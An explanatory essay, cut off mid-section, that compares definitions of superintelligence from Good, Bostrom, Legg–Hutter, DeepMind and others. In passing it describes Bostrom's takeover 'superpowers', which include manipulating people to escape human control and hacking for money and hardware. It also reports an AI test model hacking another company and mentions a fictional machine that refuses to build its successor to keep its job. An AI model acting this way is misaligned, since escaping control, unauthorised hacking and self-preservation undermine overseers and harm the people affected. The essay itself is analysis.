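# Definitions of superintelligence by self-learning, coding, and emotional or ethical judgement

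## What people mean by superintelligence, and the terms needed to discuss it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human one. Newspapers and company glossaries tend to introduce it by what it would do. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* starts from AI that redesigns and upgrades its own intelligence "without ongoing human intervention". Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* lists programming with mathematics, language and research among the fields in which a superintelligence would excel simultaneously. Walker's glossary entry, *Superintelligence (ASI)*, mentions both emotional intelligence and the potential to self-improve. Together, these descriptions give an everyday picture of a machine that teaches itself, writes code better than people do, and makes emotional or ethical decisions on its own.

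Two popular accounts differ on whether superintelligence includes emotional skill. One treats it as a mark of superintelligence. The other, ICAEW's *Superintelligence*, an accountancy body's explainer, describes a machine that thinks in "pure, cold logic" and raises the problem of how anyone could code compassion or fairness into it.

Scholars usually define superintelligence by comparing a system's performance with that of humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem or planning a budget. Many writers, including Rafizadeh, repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't mention self-teaching, coding or ethics, and although some of these may follow from it, showing that they do requires a separate argument.

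### Three forms of definition

A **threshold definition** compares a system's performance with that of humans over a range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses one in a petition. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition as describing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

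Every threshold definition has to specify which tasks count and which people the system has to beat, known as the human baseline. Writers choose very different baselines. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the best humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports two baselines in use among experts: the brightest individual minds and the combined intelligence of humanity. The second is much higher, because a system could beat every living mathematician individually and still produce less than the mathematics profession does.

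A **capability checklist** lists particular abilities that a system must have. IBM's *AI superintelligence* relays one from an expert named Smolinski: inductive and deductive reasoning, creativity, mental models, real-time learning and consciousness. The last item shows how far a checklist can drift from a threshold. A machine might outperform everybody at everything and still fail Smolinski's list because it had no experiences. (Smolinski also jokes that six computer scientists would give twelve definitions.)

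The items on any checklist of abilities are hard to justify, but psychology is one source for them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on over a century of ability testing, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. The paper is about human-level AI rather than superintelligence. Its list includes continual learning, under long-term memory storage, but covers working out what other people think and feel only as one narrow skill within reasoning. Ethical judgement and programming have no entries of their own.

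A **consequence definition** classifies a system by what it could bring about. Under one such definition, an AI is superintelligent if it could defeat all of humanity combined. These definitions are easy to confuse with forecasts. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought whose members expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough for military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. That is a prediction, and it could be wrong. If superintelligence were defined as whatever gives its builder that advantage, the claim would be true by definition.

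Crossing the threshold for superintelligence may also be neither necessary nor sufficient for large consequences. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human capabilities would already pose the danger in its title. A system that outclassed everyone at cognitive work but ran on an isolated computer might have very little effect.

Definitions often mix these forms. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". This sets a threshold, but the mention of military capacity also implies a consequence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines a threshold with a checklist. An agent must beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin (for example, two standard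 errors) and keep improving itself at an accelerating rate.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet. Having four equal sides is necessary for being a square, but it is not sufficient, because a rhombus has them too. Having four equal sides and a right angle is sufficient, because any shape with both is a square. Evidence is weaker than either kind of condition. A shape that came out of a box of bathroom tiles is probably a square, but it might not be.

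On the Kardashev-style scale, a system is superintelligent if and only if it meets every requirement, so one that beat every expert group at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, also from autumn 2025, requires only that a superintelligence far exceed the best human brains in virtually all domains. It puts systems that can also improve their own architecture in a further category, "ultraintelligence".

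Popular accounts most often go wrong by treating superhuman ability at one task as sufficient for superintelligence. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if superintelligence only meant exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator would have it, because no person can match one at arithmetic. A chess engine is a harder case because chess looks much more like thinking than long division does, but an engine that beats every grandmaster still cannot explain the rules to a child or plan a train journey. *AI as IA* (2025) uses Bostrom's term "domain-specific" superintelligence for such machines and distinguishes it from superintelligence in the strict sense. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason.

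The same reasoning applies to coding. It is a better candidate than chess because software is used in so many other fields, but a system that programmed better than any human would still have shown superhuman skill in only one field. That would be evidence, perhaps strong evidence, of broader ability.

Strictly, no single skill is necessary for superintelligence, because "nearly all" leaves room for exceptions. A superintelligence could presumably be bad at a narrow task such as writing limericks, but it would need any ability that a great many other tasks depend on. Learning from experience looks like one of those abilities, since people do much of their work badly on the first day and well after a year.

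Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that in turn builds better AI, is neither necessary nor sufficient for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat it as one of four possible routes, alongside larger scale, new kinds of algorithm and large collectives of AI systems. They also note that such loops often level off.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Writers set the bar at different heights. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is more demanding, so one system could be AGI for the first group and fall short for the second. *Superintelligence Strategy* would rather avoid the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AGI a vague goalpost,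 because an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify for want of folding clothes, while keeping "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. (Hendrycks had a hand in both papers. The later one leaves out motor skills, which disposes of the laundry.)

The gap between AGI and superintelligence can be very large. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in about a tenth of the time. They restrict the hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, the experts could first build a superintelligence to do the work, and the human baseline would have no upper bound.

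The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is unclear. A system that matched experts in every field but surpassed them in none would already be more capable than any one person. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of their own definition. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. So even a long list of superhuman feats is not enough to make a system superintelligent, because the tasks it still does poorly matter as much.

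### Language models, chatbots and agents

Most of the systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called **weights**.

Developers begin with more or less random weights and run text through the network. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over a vast quantity of writing, which Campanella (2024) puts at billions of web pages for ChatGPT. Through training, the weights come to encode, in some form, the rules of grammar and facts such as the boiling point of water, because these improve the predictions. Programmers don't enter them by hand. Further rounds of training usually follow,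 in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer, or code that passes its tests.

After a model is released, its weights normally stay the same, however many people use it. Instead, the contents of the **context window** change. This is the text the model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has added. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the next recipe will probably contain no nuts, because the remark is still in the window. A new conversation won't include that information unless the company's software saved a note of it and added it to the new window.

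"It learned" can mean that a model's weights changed lastingly or that information is in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly separate long-term storage from working memory, which a context window resembles. Saved notes don't fit neatly into either category, because they can outlast the window without changing the weights. "Teaches itself" usually suggests continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after release, retains what it learns, and doesn't lose earlier skills. A model that uses its context window well may not be able to do this.

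A **chatbot** is a language model that a company offers to users through conversation. It is much more general than a chess engine because text can carry almost any cognitive task, from drafting a contract to writing a mathematical proof. BGR's *What Is AI Superintelligence?* nevertheless calls today's AI narrow because developers train it for specific tasks such as generating text. Some people think this generality already puts chatbots level with humans. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* imagines an objector who asks who is to say ChatGPT is dumber than humans, when it holds deep emotional conversations and writes code, which many humans can't do. The July 2025 reply is that ChatGPT still seems duller than a human in some deep sense, and not only because chatbots have limited memories of past events.

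An **agent** is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It differs from a chatbot mostly in the software around the model, called the harness. If the goal is to repair a faulty program, the harness puts the goal and a list of available tools into the context window. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the window. The model then outputs a change to the code and a request to run the tests, and the harness returns the results. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. A chatbot with the same weights could only have described the repair. An agent's success therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise its score without any change to the weights.

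### Ability, reliability and permission

Rafizadeh's phrase about AI that upgrades itself without ongoing human intervention implies that the system can upgrade itself, that it does so reliably enough to need no help, and that people have let it go ahead without their approval. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

One real success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but reliability is how often it succeeds. Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), assuming that errors are independent and it has no chance to correct them. How much this matters depends on the work. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may be very useful for writing proofs that software can easily check, but the same success rate would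 be unacceptable for an agent in charge of a payroll.

People and institutions decide whether a system is allowed to act without human approval, and their decision doesn't change how intelligent the system is. A bank can let a crude formula refuse loans without human review, and a hospital can require a doctor's signature even where its software is better at diagnosis. When a popular account describes a machine as making ethical decisions "on its own", it may be describing little more than how somebody set up the approvals.

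Agents complicate this, because a system with tools can act without permission. CBS News reports that an AI model under test at OpenAI went rogue and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Such an episode is evidence about the system's ability and how well the developers' controls worked, but it does not show that the system's judgement was good enough to be trusted with the decision.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of governance rest on an unstated assumption that the governing and the governed have comparable minds, and that core requirements of governance fail when they do not. On this argument, a large enough lead in ability would count against giving a system binding authority over people, rather than eventually justifying it.

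## How theorists have defined superintelligence

Most later definitions of superintelligence derive from one by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition sets a threshold, which a machine meets only if it far surpasses the best person at every intellectual task.

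### Good's argument from machine design

Good drew a very large conclusion from this definition in a single sentence. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines. Since humans designed it, it should be able to design something better than itself.
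4. The better machine can do the same, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The definition in step 1 is based on how well the machine performs, and self-improvement is only a consequence. The machine would still be ultraintelligent by Good's standard if its owners used it only for tax law and never gave it an engineering problem.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from the definition alone, because it depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of design ability, and each gain is half the previous one, so the score rises by 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good claimed, but none reaches 200. If each machine instead scores 50% higher than the one before, which Good's premises also allow, the tenth successor scores about 5,800.

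Genewein and colleagues discuss a still faster possibility, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. On paper this gives infinite growth in a finite time. They add that nobody knows how soon friction would slow such growth in AI research. Good had considered the possibility of a limit himself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it did not. (He also guessed that all this would happen by 1978.)

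Step 3 has a less obvious gap, because Good compares the machine with individual people, but no individual designs a modern AI system. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, made a similar point in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a single brain doesn't produce intelligence greater than its own, and that building AI is the work of a whole civilisation. A machine that narrowly beat every engineer might therefore be a worse designer than the company that built it. I think this is a real problem for the argument as Good stated it, although his condition that the machine "far surpass" people reduces the problem, and the ability to copy the machine reduces it more. If one machine can do the work of an excellent engineer, its owners can run ten thousand of them, provided they have enough computers.

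Good's remarks on self-improvement are rather offhand. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. So he treats building a successor as the main route and self-modification as an alternative if a machine refuses to build one.

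Coding matters to the argument because it is one means of carrying out step 4. Good was thinking about hardware at least as much as software. In his 1962 version, people educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Today, much of the work of designing an AI system is programming, which includes writing the training code, the tests and the harness. A system that could do all of this would have a large part of what step 4 requires, but it would still need good ideas about what to try, experiments to test them, and chips to run the experiments on.

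Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain artificial neural circuitry and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. But he didn't include learning in his definition, and he didn't include good conduct either. He thought people would never have to invent anything else after the first such machine, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. He wouldn't have needed that condition if his definition already required docility.

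### Bostrom's wordings of 1998 and 2014

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in almost every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Of the standard definitions, this comes closest to the popular picture of a machine with emotional and ethical judgement. A system that could prove theorems but couldn't tell when it had offended somebody would fail on social skills. General wisdom is vaguer. It plausibly includes giving sound advice about a hard moral choice, though Bostrom didn't say so.

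Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the source of the widely repeated definition, drops the list and refers only to "virtually all domains of interest". It also drops the phrase "best human brains", which makes the human baseline less exact. Bostrom calls this version tentative in the passage that *AI as IA* quotes.

I doubt that dropping the examples changed much. Social skill is surely a domain of interest, so a superintelligence would still need it unless social skill were one of the few exceptions. Between the two definitions, in a short 2009 essay, Bostrom also explained that he used "intelligence" to mean the whole range of cognitive capacities, including social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts". But a reader who sees only the 2014 wording has to work this out, and could easily picture a giant calculator instead.

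Neither wording specifies what the intellect is made of, whether it is conscious, or what its goals are. Bostrom argues separately for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore be wise about morality in his sense without acting morally.

Neither wording mentions programming or self-improvement. In a later section of the 1998 paper, Bostrom predicts a feedback loop in which AIs help to build better AIs, but he presents it as a reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. He adds that even if nobody improved the software and the AIs learned no new skills, faster processors alone would make them think faster. With speeds doubling every 18 months, an AI that began at human pace would think eight times as fast after four and a half years. Bostrom reports that an intellect with about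 the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed has been called "weak superintelligence."

He also points out that once one AI has mastered a field, others can load a copy of its program or weights and immediately perform as well. An individual system could then be excellent at medicine without having learned any medicine itself, which counts against treating self-learning as essential.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

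The 2014 book includes weak superintelligence as one of three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A **speed superintelligence** does what a human does, only much faster. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A **quality superintelligence** can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice, much as humans can do algebra and dogs can't.

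Each form is suited to different work. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel finish only slightly sooner than one. Ten people gain more when checking ten thousand invoices, because they can divide the pile. The guide suggests that a fast enough individual can do anything a comparable group can by working through the parts one after another. The strongest possible exception it offers is that groups combine different kinds of knowledge, but a single fast system could also vary its approach.

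In 1998, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they are worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In 2014, he allowed that a group could qualify as a collective superintelligence, but only if its overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeded that of any existing cognitive system. Today's companies still don't qualify, now because their performance falls short of that standard.

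Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do immediately (its direct reach) from what it could do after building whatever else it needed (its indirect reach). The three forms differ in direct reach, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the others. This is Good's argument applied to kinds of intelligence, and it has the same weakness, since "eventually" might mean a very long time.

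### The strategic superpowers

Bostrom's book separately lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. This list is easy to mistake for a definition of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains how the AI could use each one. Intelligence amplification lets the system make itself smarter. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation wins support and could help it escape human control. Hacking lets it steal money and hardware. Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would fund the rest.

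Two of the three popular capabilities appear clearly in this list. Self-improvement corresponds to intelligence amplification. Coding falls partly under intelligence amplification, for which the book blog Productivity Readers gives AI programming as the example, and partly under hacking. Emotional skill appears only as part of social manipulation, where recognising what people feel helps in getting them to do things, and the list does not include ethical judgement.

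That omission makes sense because Bostrom was asking which abilities would make a system dangerous, and moral insight isn't an obvious candidate. The list is therefore poor evidence about what superintelligence is. A system could have some of the superpowers without the rest, and AIs may have very uneven skills. But the guide notes that one narrow skill could produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. That would make AI research, and the coding it involves, unusually important but not sufficient.

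### The Legg–Hutter measure

"Nearly all cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks count and how much each one matters. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter answered both questions mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

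The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far, including the rewards it has received.
- μ is an environment, which means a task together with the world it takes place in. After each action it returns an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a fixed opponent, with a reward for winning, is one environment.
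- E is the set of all computable environments, scaled so that the total reward in each lies between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some agreed computer.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ(π) is the agent's final score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 1 bit has weight 1/2, one that needs 2 bits has 1/4, and one that needs 3 bits has 1/8. Real environments need far longer programs, but the sum is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose there are only these three environments, and two agents score as follows.

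| Agent | Score at weight 1/2 | Score at weight 1/4 | Score at weight 1/8 | Weighted total | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.47 |

Agent A is perfect at the simplest task and useless at everything else. Agent B is mediocre at the simplest task and decent at the others, and most people would probably call it the more general of the two. The weighted total ranks A first, while equal weights rank B first, so the order depends entirely on how much each task counts.

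Adding more environments would not raise B's score above A's. With the standard way of encoding programs, the weights sum to at most 1, so the remaining environments in E have a combined weight of at most 1/8. Even if B scored perfectly in all of them and A scored zero, B's total would be at most 0.45.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Suppose someone had a program that computed K for any text. They could write a second program that went through all possible texts in order and printed the first one whose K was more than a billion bits. The second program would add only a few lines to the first, so it would be much shorter than a billion bits. (If it weren't, they could pick a bigger number.) But it would print a text that no program that short can print, so the first program can't exist. The same goes for environments, since a text can describe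 each of them.

The shortest description of an environment is hard to find in practice because some programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones. Any description that works puts an upper limit on K, but a searcher can't always rule out that a shorter program, still running, would eventually produce the same thing.

The choice of "agreed computer" is a more serious problem for an objective ranking. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another, which changes the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure "entirely subjective", because a contrived choice of computer can give an unintelligent agent a high score.

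Even so, the measure shows what a very broad definition includes. The agent starts without knowing the rules of its environment and has to learn them from observations and rewards, so the score requires learning from experience but not self-redesign. Programming and social skill count only where they earn reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that the computable tasks include all the computable cooperative ones. Ethics would count only through the rewards, and E contains environments that reward cruelty as well as ones that reward kindness.

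### Performance and generality in "Levels of AGI"

A more practical approach is to separate how well a system performs from how widely it performs. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Levels of AGI* (2024), which places systems on a grid. One axis is generality, with two values: narrow systems handle a clearly limited set of tasks, and general systems handle a wide range of non-physical ones, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance, which starts at "No AI" and then has five levels:

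- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than all humans.

The word "skilled" limits the comparison on programming to people who can program. Outperforming a population in which most people have never written code therefore doesn't make a system Competent.

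In a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality, superintelligence is a general system at the Superhuman level. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, is also rated Superhuman, but it is narrow. The grid makes it hard to mistake a calculator or chess engine for a superintelligence, because better performance at a narrow task doesn't make a system general. A general system's rating depends on its performance over most cognitive tasks, so a system rated Competent may well be Superhuman at some of them.

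The grid includes learning in its definition of generality, since a system that cannot learn new skills will not cover a wide range of tasks for long. It leaves out self-improvement because Morris and colleagues wanted to rate what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They also put autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to agent, so a system's autonomy depends partly on how people choose to use it.

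### Superintelligence as better than a research field

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, borrow from each of these approaches. Their definition of AGI corresponds to the Competent level of the grid. Their definition of superintelligence resembles the top level, but requires a system to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts, whereas Morris and colleagues require it to beat only individuals.

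That change closes the gap in Good's third step. A system that outperforms groups the size of a whole research field would also outperform the organisations that build AI, so it is much safer to conclude that it could design better AI. The change also makes the definition much harder to meet, since a machine could be smarter than every individual who has ever lived and still not outperform such groups.

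Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter measure to support the idea of a continuum, with AGI some way along it and superintelligence a good deal further on, so that the exact boundaries matter less. They don't try to compute a score for anything. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Hutter, is at the far end because it gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run it, and real systems can only approximate it. AIXI is also a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say it is fairer to compare it with a language model's design and training procedure than with a finished model, which has already been trained on text from the internet when AIXI has yet to learn anything.

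They also considered a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This definition has some appeal because it needs no hypothetical experts. They rejected it because the bar might be much higher still, since people with powerful AI tools might continue to add something for a long time. They also worry that the name is misleading, because humans would still be needed to get the system to produce outputs that humans find worthwhile.

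The definition does not require a superintelligence to be a single entity. One superintelligence might consist of millions of copies running at once and sharing what they learn. An individual copy could have fixed weights while the collection kept acquiring skills, so whether the system teaches itself depends partly on whether "the system" means one copy or the whole collection.

### A definition with self-improvement built in

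Unlike Good, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires AI systems to improve themselves to reach its higher levels, so it has to include a way to measure self-improvement.

The basic quantity, written κ, is the growth in a system's capability per unit of resources that the system itself decides to spend. To credit a change, an evaluator tests the system before and after it, and tests a frozen copy at the same two times. Suppose the system's score rises from 60 to 70 while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 64, perhaps because the testing conditions became easier. The system gets credit for 6 points, the 10 it gained minus the 4 that would have come anyway. The evaluator also records how much of the work of proposing, implementing and checking the change happened without people. If a human prompt specified the change, the system gets no credit for proposing it.

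The scale also has two "closure" tests, one of whether a system can maintain itself as its surroundings change and one of whether it can expand what it does. These tests make it possible to check a loose claim like "self-improving AI" and find it false. The scale is only a proposed test so far, because its worked examples are synthetic and don't show that any real system passes.

The paper's introduction describes superintelligent agents as better than humans at any task, which is a threshold. The paper also sets out a theorem that an agent two levels below superintelligence will reach it over time if it improves fast enough and meets certain other conditions. If continued improvement is also part of the definition of superintelligence, some of the theorem's conclusion is already in its premises, which makes it less informative. It seems better to use κ to measure where a system is heading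 and to classify the system by its current performance.

The scale's ten axes include self-revision and sociality, but none is specifically for programming or ethical judgement. The scale combines the axis scores with a weighted geometric mean, so a low score on one axis reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, nine axes at 1 and one at 0.01 give an ordinary average of 0.90 and a geometric mean of 0.63. Using a geometric mean is a choice about what to value, like the choice of weights in the table above.

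### Whether "more intelligent than humans" has one meaning

The freedom to choose weights raises an objection to defining superintelligence at all. If intelligence isn't one quantity, "more intelligent than humans" may have no single meaning. Psychologists can summarise human ability with a single number because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Machines don't necessarily follow this pattern. Calculators, for example, are very good at arithmetic but can't do most other mental tasks.

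Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. If one program needed a thousand practice games to learn chess and another needed ten million to play equally well, they have the same skill, but on Chollet's account the first is more intelligent. Developers can increase a system's skill by giving it enough data, so under a definition based only on performance, a system could count as superintelligent merely because it had practised more than anyone alive.

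This is a good objection to short lists of tasks but a weaker one to "nearly all cognitive tasks", because learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples is itself a very common cognitive task. A system that needed ten million attempts where a person needs ten would fall behind whenever something new came up, so it would not meet the threshold.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the idea of a continuum. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls it a fallacy to assume that success at narrow tasks is a step towards general intelligence. She also doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and common sense, as engineers would need to do to increase intelligence alone. If she is right, the direct progression from AGI to superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' report is misleading, and a machine might become highly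 capable in other ways without first becoming anything like a human mind.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that even humans have general intelligence. He thinks people are highly specialised and don't notice because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. He argues this partly by counting the possible rules for turning 60 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^60 possible combinations of inputs, or roughly 10^18, and each could get either answer, so there are 2^(2^60) possible rules. If about 3 × 10^15 bits are enough to describe a brain, then brains can carry out at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of these rules, which is a tiny share. The share would be even smaller with as many inputs as the optic nerve has fibres, which is about a million.

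LeCun's arithmetic is sound, but I don't think it seriously weakens definitions of superintelligence. Nearly all of those rules are random tables with no pattern, and nobody has any use for them. The Legg–Hutter measure gives them almost no weight, because the shortest description of a random table is about as long as the table. Bostrom restricts his definition to domains "of interest". LeCun does show that "general" always means general over some set of tasks that people care about, and definitions should state this openly.

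The best reply to all three is that a system ahead on every task can be ranked first without a common scale. If we add a third agent, C, to the earlier table with scores of 1, 0.7 and 0.7, it beats B on every task, ties with A on the first and beats A on the other two. C therefore has the highest total under any set of weights above zero. People who disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent would still agree that C is more intelligent than either. Good's definition already has this form, since his machine surpasses everyone at each activity.

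Good's intelligence explosion also does not require a single scale of intelligence. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), pointed out that it requires only some capacity, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence, that helps a system build successors with more of the same capacity, and a link between that capacity and other abilities people care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate, but experiments are needed to determine how closely it is linked to, say, social skill.

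The reply does not cover systems that are ahead on some tasks and behind on others, which includes every system built so far. It also works fully only for definitions that require superiority on "all tasks", and most say "nearly all". A critic can then treat the exceptions as the most important tasks, and someone has to argue, for example, that writing limericks matters less than medicine. "Far exceeds" also requires a way to measure how much better a system is at each task, even if not across tasks. Time and cost can often provide this measure. Producing a proof in an hour instead of a year, for example, is far better by any standard. It is much harder to say what it would mean to be ten times better than a wise friend at advising someone whether to leave a marriage.

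## Whether emotional and ethical judgement belongs in the definition

Advising someone on whether to leave a marriage takes both emotional and ethical judgement. Popular accounts of superintelligence tend to treat the two as one, and "emotional judgement" alone covers several things that can exist separately.

### Recognising, responding, feeling and caring

If a man writes "I'm fine, honestly" to a chatbot the day after his mother's funeral, recognising his emotion means working out that he is probably not fine. Responding well means writing something that helps him, which might be a question about his mother rather than a list of tips for coping with bereavement. Feeling would mean that the chatbot itself experienced something like sadness. Caring would mean that it pursued his welfare as an end in itself, so that it would encourage him to ring his sister even if its owner earned more from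 a longer chat.

People who are skilled at reading and responding to emotions often don't care about the person involved, and people who care often lack the skill. A good con artist spots loneliness at once and knows exactly what to say, but doesn't care about the victim. A devoted parent may feel and care intensely and still say the wrong thing.

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer gave the best-known academic account of emotional intelligence in 1990. They described it as a set of skills for appraising and expressing emotions accurately, regulating them in oneself and others, and using feelings to plan and solve problems. These skills don't include kindness, so a con artist could have high emotional intelligence. Some of them require having emotions to express and regulate. A machine without feelings couldn't have them all, though it might still surpass everyone at the skills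 that concern other people.

Those skills don't obviously require feelings. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor took up the worry that robots without empathy would overlook human needs. He suggested giving them a theory of those needs, including which behaviour to watch for, so that they could infer emotions without sharing them. People do something similar when they comfort a friend through an illness they have never had themselves.

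Bostrom's 2014 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and doesn't require it to have feelings. In the passage that *AI as IA* quotes, he grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his subject is the causes and effects of superintelligence.

A threshold definition should include recognising emotions and responding to them, because teaching, nursing, negotiating and much other work depend on these abilities. It should not require a system to feel emotions. Nor should it require a system to care about people, because caring concerns its aims rather than its abilities. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely good at "persuading and manipulating", which would require it to understand people but not to wish them well.

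### The case for including ethical judgement

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the main argument for including ethical judgement. If ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", meaning that moral questions have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, then a mind that is better at both should get more of the answers right.

Bostrom concludes that people could hand over many investigations and decisions to a superintelligence. If they were unsure how to value an outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have valued it after thinking for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it what they had meant by a badly worded request. Both answers would be predictions about people, so a system might make them well even if there were no moral truths to discover.

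A superintelligence needs any ability that a great many other tasks depend on, and ethical judgement is another such ability. A judge who couldn't tell a serious betrayal from a trivial one would be bad at the job, however well she knew the statutes. Much moral disagreement is also partly factual. People who argue over whether to build a dam may share most of their values but disagree about how many villages it would flood, and a superintelligence should be far better than people at answering that sort of question.

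The argument gives a reason to expect better moral *thinking*, and Bostrom claims no more than that. He says in the same paper that the designers would choose the system's original motives, which might be good or completely arbitrary.

### The orthogonality thesis

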